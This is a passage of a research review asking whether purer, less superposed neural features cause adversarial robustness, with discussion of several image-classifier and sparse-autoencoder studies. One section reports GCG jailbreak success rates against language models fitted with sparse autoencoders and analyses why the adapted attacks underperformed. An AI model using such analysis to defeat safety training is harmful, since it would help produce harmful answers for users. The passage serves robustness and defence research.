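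Purification would produce nearly the same results. Suppose that, in the dense-mixture example, the on-manifold directions for an input are the patterns present in it. The mixed network then has 64% of its squared gradient on absent patterns, and the pure network has none. Removing the mixtures would eliminate off-manifold sensitivity but reduce on-manifold sensitivity by only about 7%. The results are therefore as consistent with several methods purifying the features as with regularisation that leaves purity unchanged.

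### Whether readable gradients indicate pure features

A readable gradient doesn't prove that the neurons behind it are pure. Suppose one neuron has weight 1 on a wheel and 0.5 on a sofa cushion, another has 1 on the wheel and $-0.5$ on the cushion, and the network adds their outputs. On a picture of a wheel, both neurons fire and the cushion weights cancel, so the gradient shows only a wheel. But neither neuron is pure, and the first also responds to a cushion when there is no wheel.

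Pure features can also give an unreadable gradient. If a network has a pure detector for each of 10,000 patterns and adds up their outputs without thresholds, its gradient contains all 10,000 patterns and looks like noise. A picture of the output's gradient shows what the whole network is sensitive to near one image, but not how the network divides this sensitivity among its neurons.

Readability isn't a precise guide to robustness either. Kaur and colleagues compared the noise-trained network with one that combined smoothing with adversarial training. The combined method had much higher guaranteed accuracy in earlier work, but the two networks' pictures looked about equally good. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the most strongly regularised networks were less sensitive to perturbations than those with the most readable gradients.

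There is nevertheless some evidence that aligned gradients can also cause robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without relying on robust training. The networks became significantly more robust on several datasets and architectures, and adding the same objective to adversarial training improved robustness further. But an objective that acts on input gradients is itself a kind of gradient regularisation, so the result doesn't show that purer features were responsible.

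The evidence therefore supports the rival explanation strongly for gradients but only weakly for purity. Noise and gradient penalties can produce readable gradients without attacks, but these experiments don't show whether such methods also remove dense mixtures.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A fair comparison would train the same architecture in several ways and select networks with equal clean accuracy. Otherwise, a network might appear purer or more robust only because it has stopped using some of the information in the images. The attack should also be small enough that the less robust networks still get some images right. Barsbey and colleagues usually test ordinarily trained networks with attacks a quarter of the standard size, because at full size these networks all score close to zero.

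One group of networks should train on random noise. If noise makes features just as pure but gives less robustness, purity isn't sufficient for robustness. If it gives the same robustness without making features purer, purity isn't necessary.

The measure of purity must not depend on attacks or on images made from gradients, because both are closely tied to robustness. On synthetic data, researchers can read the strength of the traces directly from the weights. For photographs, Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse reconstruction is probably the best substitute, although it assumes that a few true patterns can rebuild an image.

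The networks should also have equal input gradients, measured both at natural images and at points nearby, because the gradient can be small at an image but large a short distance away. This control is the hardest to interpret because it can also remove the benefit of purity. In the worked example, the mixture makes the network fragile because it makes the gradient 1.8 times as long. Matching the gradients would remove that effect along with the effect of regularisation, so purity could matter a great deal and still show no benefit. Researchers would therefore need to compare the networks both with and without matching. If purer networks were more robust only without matching, purity would be one way of reducing sensitivity, and other ways might work as well. If they were still more robust after matching, purity would have some effect beyond reducing the gradient.

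None of the studies in the table meets all of these conditions.

| Study | Equal clean accuracy | Equal input gradient | Random-noise group | Independent purity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Srinivas and colleagues | No, but they report it at each strength | No | Yes | No |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Nearly, in the Swin Transformer test | No, but equal weight size in some tests | No | No |
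| Stevinson and colleagues (weight decay) | Not reported | No | No | No |
| Gorton and Lewis (image classifiers) | No | No | No | Partly |

Gorton and Lewis are rated "partly" because their measure of purity, the error of a sparse autoencoder, doesn't depend on an attack but can fall for reasons other than purer features. They also note that they could not change superposition directly in real networks, so they could only vary robustness and observe the effect on the autoencoders. Allen-Zhu and Li use a better measure, sparse reconstruction, but their normally trained and adversarially trained networks differ by 20 points in clean accuracy at an attack size of 8/255.

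The quickest way to fill the gap may be to extend the CIFAR-10 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues by measuring feature purity, which they did not do. Those experiments already cover gradient penalties, noise and adversarial training at many strengths, so they should include networks trained by different methods that have similar clean accuracy and similar gradients.

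## Changing purity directly and measuring robustness

Several groups have changed the purity of a network's features, in one sense or another, and measured the effect on robustness, with mixed results. Most changed class selectivity or sparsity, which are easier to control than purity in the strict sense. None measured dense mixtures.

### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, controlled class selectivity with an extra term in the training loss:

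$$-\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l}.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second contains the class selectivity index $SI$, averaged over the $U_l$ units of each convolutional layer and then over the $L$ layers. It rewards selectivity when $\alpha$ is positive and penalises it when $\alpha$ is negative. They trained a ResNet18 and a ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

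Lowering selectivity made the networks more robust to natural corruptions such as noise and changes in brightness. In the ResNet18, setting $\alpha$ to $-2$ raised the average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. The ResNet50 improved on 14 of 15 types and the ResNet20 on 14 of 19. Clean accuracy also depends on $\alpha$, but the results were broadly the same after dividing accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy.

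Attacks had the opposite effect. Under both FGSM and PGD, the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy as the attacks got stronger. (One sentence in the paper gives the reverse order, which must be a slip, since it contradicts the abstract and the figure captions.)

The attacks were not very strong. The experiments used one-step FGSM and PGD with a limit of 16/255 and a step size of 0.0001. At that step size, 40 steps, the number given for one of the analyses, can move a pixel value at most 0.004 from its starting point. This is about one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Reaching the limit would take more than 600 steps.

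Leavitt and Morcos checked for hidden gradients by attacking ordinary networks and testing the resulting images on the other networks. The highly selective networks again did better under strong perturbations, so hidden gradients can't explain the whole effect. But perturbations are usually weaker against a network they weren't made for, so this check doesn't replace a stronger direct attack.

The selectivity term also seems to regularise the input gradient. As selectivity rose, the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs became smaller, as it does under a gradient penalty. One possible reason is that highly selective networks were less accurate on clean images. Less accurate networks often give less confident scores, which change less when the input changes. The effect doesn't come from the term shrinking the weights directly, because multiplying all of a unit's activations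 by the same factor leaves its selectivity index unchanged.

Training for robustness changed selectivity in turn. PGD training raised it, while AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted images, lowered it. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness each cause the other. A common cause, such as lower input sensitivity, could explain the results for adversarial attacks equally well.

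None of this is strong evidence about purity in the strict sense. Dense mixtures barely affect the index, as in the earlier wheel-detector example, so the loss term does not directly train the network to remove them.

### Monosemantic features and noisy labels

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with features designed to be monosemantic. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels, using contrastive learning. For the monosemantic versions, they either applied a ReLU to the features during this training, which sets many of them to zero, or passed the finished features through a sparse autoencoder that kept the 256 strongest. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, with some labels replaced by wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

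| Share of wrong labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The task is still possible with 90% wrong labels because the errors are spread over 99 classes, so the correct label remains about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. The monosemantic features also did better when the test images contained random noise, or when the classifier had to recognise sketches and stylised pictures. Zhang and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks.

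Zhang and colleagues find that purer features help with noisy images, while Leavitt and Morcos find that lower class selectivity does. These results are hard to reconcile because Zhang and colleagues measure monosemanticity by the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class, which is close to class selectivity. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues changed only the final features, while Leavitt and Morcos changed every convolutional layer. Alternatively, sparsity may help by setting weak, noisy activations to zero, whether or not the remaining features are pure.

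Fine-tuning the whole network gave similar results. With only 10% of the training images, keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy on new images by 3.9 points but lowered it on the training images. Regularisers typically have this effect, and Zhang and colleagues describe monosemantic fine-tuning as an effective regulariser. They don't report a comparison with ordinary features and a more strongly regularised classifier, which would be a useful control.

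They also adapted the method to language models. LoRA is a cheap way of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction $AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. Their version, MonoLoRA, adds ReLUs (written $\sigma$):

$$y = W_0x + \sigma\big(A\,\sigma(B\,\sigma(x))\big).$$

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two tasks and measured how harmful its answers became. Before fine-tuning, the model's average harm score was 4.83.

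| Fine-tuning task | Harm score, LoRA | Harm score, MonoLoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, MonoLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (classifying sentiment) | 7.90 | 3.53 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| Dolly (following instructions) | 6.12 | 6.04 | 14.1 | 14.5 |

The difference in harm is large for SST2 and negligible for Dolly. Between 37% and 46% of the values inside the MonoLoRA corrections were zero, but sparsity isn't the same as monosemanticity, which was not measured here. The outer ReLU also prevents a correction from lowering a layer's output, which alone could keep the model closer to its original behaviour.

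Their theory adds little support. It considers inputs with two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label that says whether $x_1$ is larger. The monosemantic feature is $x_1$ and the polysemantic one is $x_1 - x_2$. They measure how well a feature separates the classes by

$$J = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_0|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within each class. With correct labels, $J$ is 6.2 for the monosemantic feature and 10.2 for the polysemantic one. Once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic feature has the higher value. But $J$ depends on the units, because doubling a feature doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator. If the polysemantic feature were $(x_1 - x_2)/2$ instead, it would have the higher $J$ at every noise level below 50%. Its sign also gives the correct label every time, which $x_1$ alone can't do.

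A simulation with 40 concepts in 20 dimensions is more convincing. Features without superposition did worse on clean data but better when the inputs were noisy or 90% of the labels were wrong.

The benefit may not carry over to language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on language-model activations with wrong labels, few examples or unbalanced classes. Adding sparse-autoencoder features to the available methods did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. But at most 50% of the labels were wrong, and Zhang and colleagues saw their largest gains above that level.

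### Sparse autoencoders inside language models

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a pretrained sparse autoencoder into one middle layer of each of six language models, so that later layers received its reconstruction instead of the original activations. The models' weights stayed the same, so the intervention changed which activations could pass through but didn't purify any neuron.

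The attacks are jailbreaks, which try to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The main one, GCG, appends 20 tokens to the request and uses gradients to improve them over 500 steps. Unlike the image attacks, it does not limit the size of the perturbation. Saiyed and colleagues adapted the attack by computing gradients through the autoencoder. The table shows the share of requests that produced harmful answers.

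| Model | No autoencoder, attacked | Autoencoder, no attack | Autoencoder, attack made for the original model | Autoencoder, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

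The adapted attack succeeded less often than the attack on the original model in all six cases. Adapting it still made it succeed much more often against the two smaller Gemma models, for example 38.1% of the time against Gemma 9B, up from 9.2%.

For the two Llama models and Mistral, however, the adapted attack was no better than sending the request without any added tokens. For both Llama models, it was also worse than an attack made for the original model. An attacker can always choose either of those options, so the optimisation must have failed to find the best attack. Saiyed and colleagues argue that hidden gradients aren't responsible, because gradients pass through the autoencoder, but those gradients can still be poor guides for an attack. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) describes this problem in spiking networks,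 whose neurons communicate in pulses. Their gradients are well defined but contain many zeros, which makes attacks harder to optimise.

Even if we take the most successful option for each model, the average is about 27%, less than half of the 59% for the original models, so some protection remains against the attacks tested. A second attack, BEAST, doesn't use gradients, but it was too weak to be much of a check. It produced harmful answers from the original models only 20% of the time, compared with 31% for requests with no attack.

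Something other than purer representations may explain the protection. Harmful answers also fell without an attack, from 31% to 16% on average, so the autoencoder changes the models' behaviour in general. Its reconstruction is inexact, and this error may disrupt a tuned string of tokens much as random noise would. Saiyed and colleagues cite an earlier defence that added noise to a model's token embeddings and cut GCG's success rate from 94% to 0%. They didn't compare their autoencoders with noise of the same size.

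Autoencoders with fewer active features gave more protection against attacks that weren't adapted to them. In Gemma 9B, attacks made for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features and 21.2% with about 310. Fewer active features usually also mean a larger reconstruction error, so noise would produce the same trend.

It is also uncertain how pure the autoencoder's features are. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Inserting such an autoencoder into a language model would test whether the protection depends on learned features.

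Autoencoder reconstruction doesn't seem to block attacks in the same way for images. Almost all of the attacks that succeeded against Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer still worked with reconstruction added, even though they hadn't been adapted to the autoencoder.

### Suppressing features in image models

Sparse autoencoders can also identify features to remove. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppressed 495 of 49,152 features to protect CLIP against typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written in the picture changes the model's answer. This gave the best results at the time on one of three benchmarks and competitive results on the other two, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

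This is closer to dropping non-robust features than to purification, because the remaining features don't change. The benchmark images are fixed, whereas an attacker who knew which features were missing could look for other weaknesses. Small pixel perturbations are also a different problem.

*MeanSparse* (2024) suppresses small variations in a feature instead of the whole feature. When the feature is close to its average value, the method replaces it with that average. This resembles the thresholds in Allen-Zhu and Li's robust classifier.

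The paper also shows why adapted attacks matter. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, an attack designed to avoid changes the method would erase lowered accuracy more than ordinary 50-step PGD, and the gap grew as the method suppressed more variation. Because the network had already been adversarially trained, the experiment can't show whether suppression could replace adversarial training.

### Sparse and perpendicular weights

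A third approach constrains the weights. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared ordinary and sparse principal component analysis (PCA) as ways to compress images before passing them to a small neural network. Ordinary PCA components can use every pixel, while sparse ones use only a few. On MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more slowly with sparse components as attacks grew stronger. This held for both white-box attacks, which use the defended classifier's own gradients, and black-box attacks, which don't. The test is fairer than many because a linear projection doesn't hide gradients.

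A component is sparse here if it uses few pixels, whether or not it represents a single pattern. Steunou and colleagues attribute the benefit of sparsity to lower sensitivity to input changes. If the final classifier is linear with weights $u$, and the rows of $W$ are the components, the whole classifier is linear with weights $W^\top u$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack then lowers the margin in proportion to $\|W^\top u\|_1$, and an $\ell_2$ attack lowers it in proportion to $\|W^\top u\|_2$. They argue that sparsity makes both norms smaller.

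This argument works for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A component of length 1 spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has an $\ell_1$ norm of 28, but one spread over 49 pixels has a norm of only 7, so the same attack moves it a quarter as far. The argument fails for $\ell_2$ attacks. Ordinary PCA components are perpendicular, so $\|W^\top u\|_2 = \|u\|_2$. Sparse components also have length 1 but needn't be perpendicular, so $\|W^\top u\|_2^2$ is the same on average and larger for some $u$. Any $\ell_2$ benefit must come from something else, such as larger margins.

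Perpendicular weight vectors are more directly relevant to dense mixtures. In the earlier example with 10,000 patterns, each mixed neuron's weight vector, scaled to length 1, has a component of about 0.27 along the shared direction $Mw^*$. If 10,000 weight vectors of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions are perpendicular, the squares of their components along that direction must add up to 1, so the typical component is 0.01, the same as in the pure network. Forcing the weights to be perpendicular would therefore remove the shared mixture without any attack.

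Robustness researchers already use such layers, but for a different reason. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives their advantage as preserving the length of their input, which means they can't amplify a perturbation. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) adds one as a defence to models that rate image quality. A gain in robustness from these layers could come from purer features or from this limit on amplification.

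### How far the results agree

The answer depends on both the meaning of purity and the kind of perturbation.

| Intervention | Kind of purity | Effect on robustness | Attack adapted to the new model? | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher class selectivity (Leavitt and Morcos) | Class selectivity | Worse or unchanged for corruptions, better for attacks | Yes, but the attacks were weak | Smaller input gradients |
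| Non-negative or sparse features (Zhang and colleagues) | Monosemanticity, judged by class | Better for noisy labels and images | No attack tested | Less overfitting |
| Autoencoder in a language model (Saiyed and colleagues) | Sparse activations | Better for jailbreaks | Yes, but it failed to find the best attack for three of six models | Reconstruction error acting as noise |
| Suppressed features in CLIP | None, since it removes features | Better for misleading words | No | Removal of the features under attack |
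| Sparse PCA (Steunou and colleagues) | Few pixels per component | Better for small perturbations | Yes | Lower sensitivity to $\ell_\infty$ changes |

Most of these interventions improved at least one kind of robustness, but they don't support a general rule that purer features are more robust. Class selectivity had opposite effects on robustness to corruptions and to attacks, and the two studies of class-based purity gave conflicting results for noisy images. The interventions that helped against attacks also lowered the network's sensitivity, removed the features under attack or made the attack harder to optimise, so purity may not have been the cause.

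The results aren't strong evidence against purification either, because a network could become more selective or sparser while keeping its dense mixtures. Training Allen-Zhu and Li's two-layer network on clean synthetic data with perpendicular weights would be a more direct test. Their theory predicts that this network would withstand the dense attack, and researchers could measure the strength of any remaining traces from its weights.
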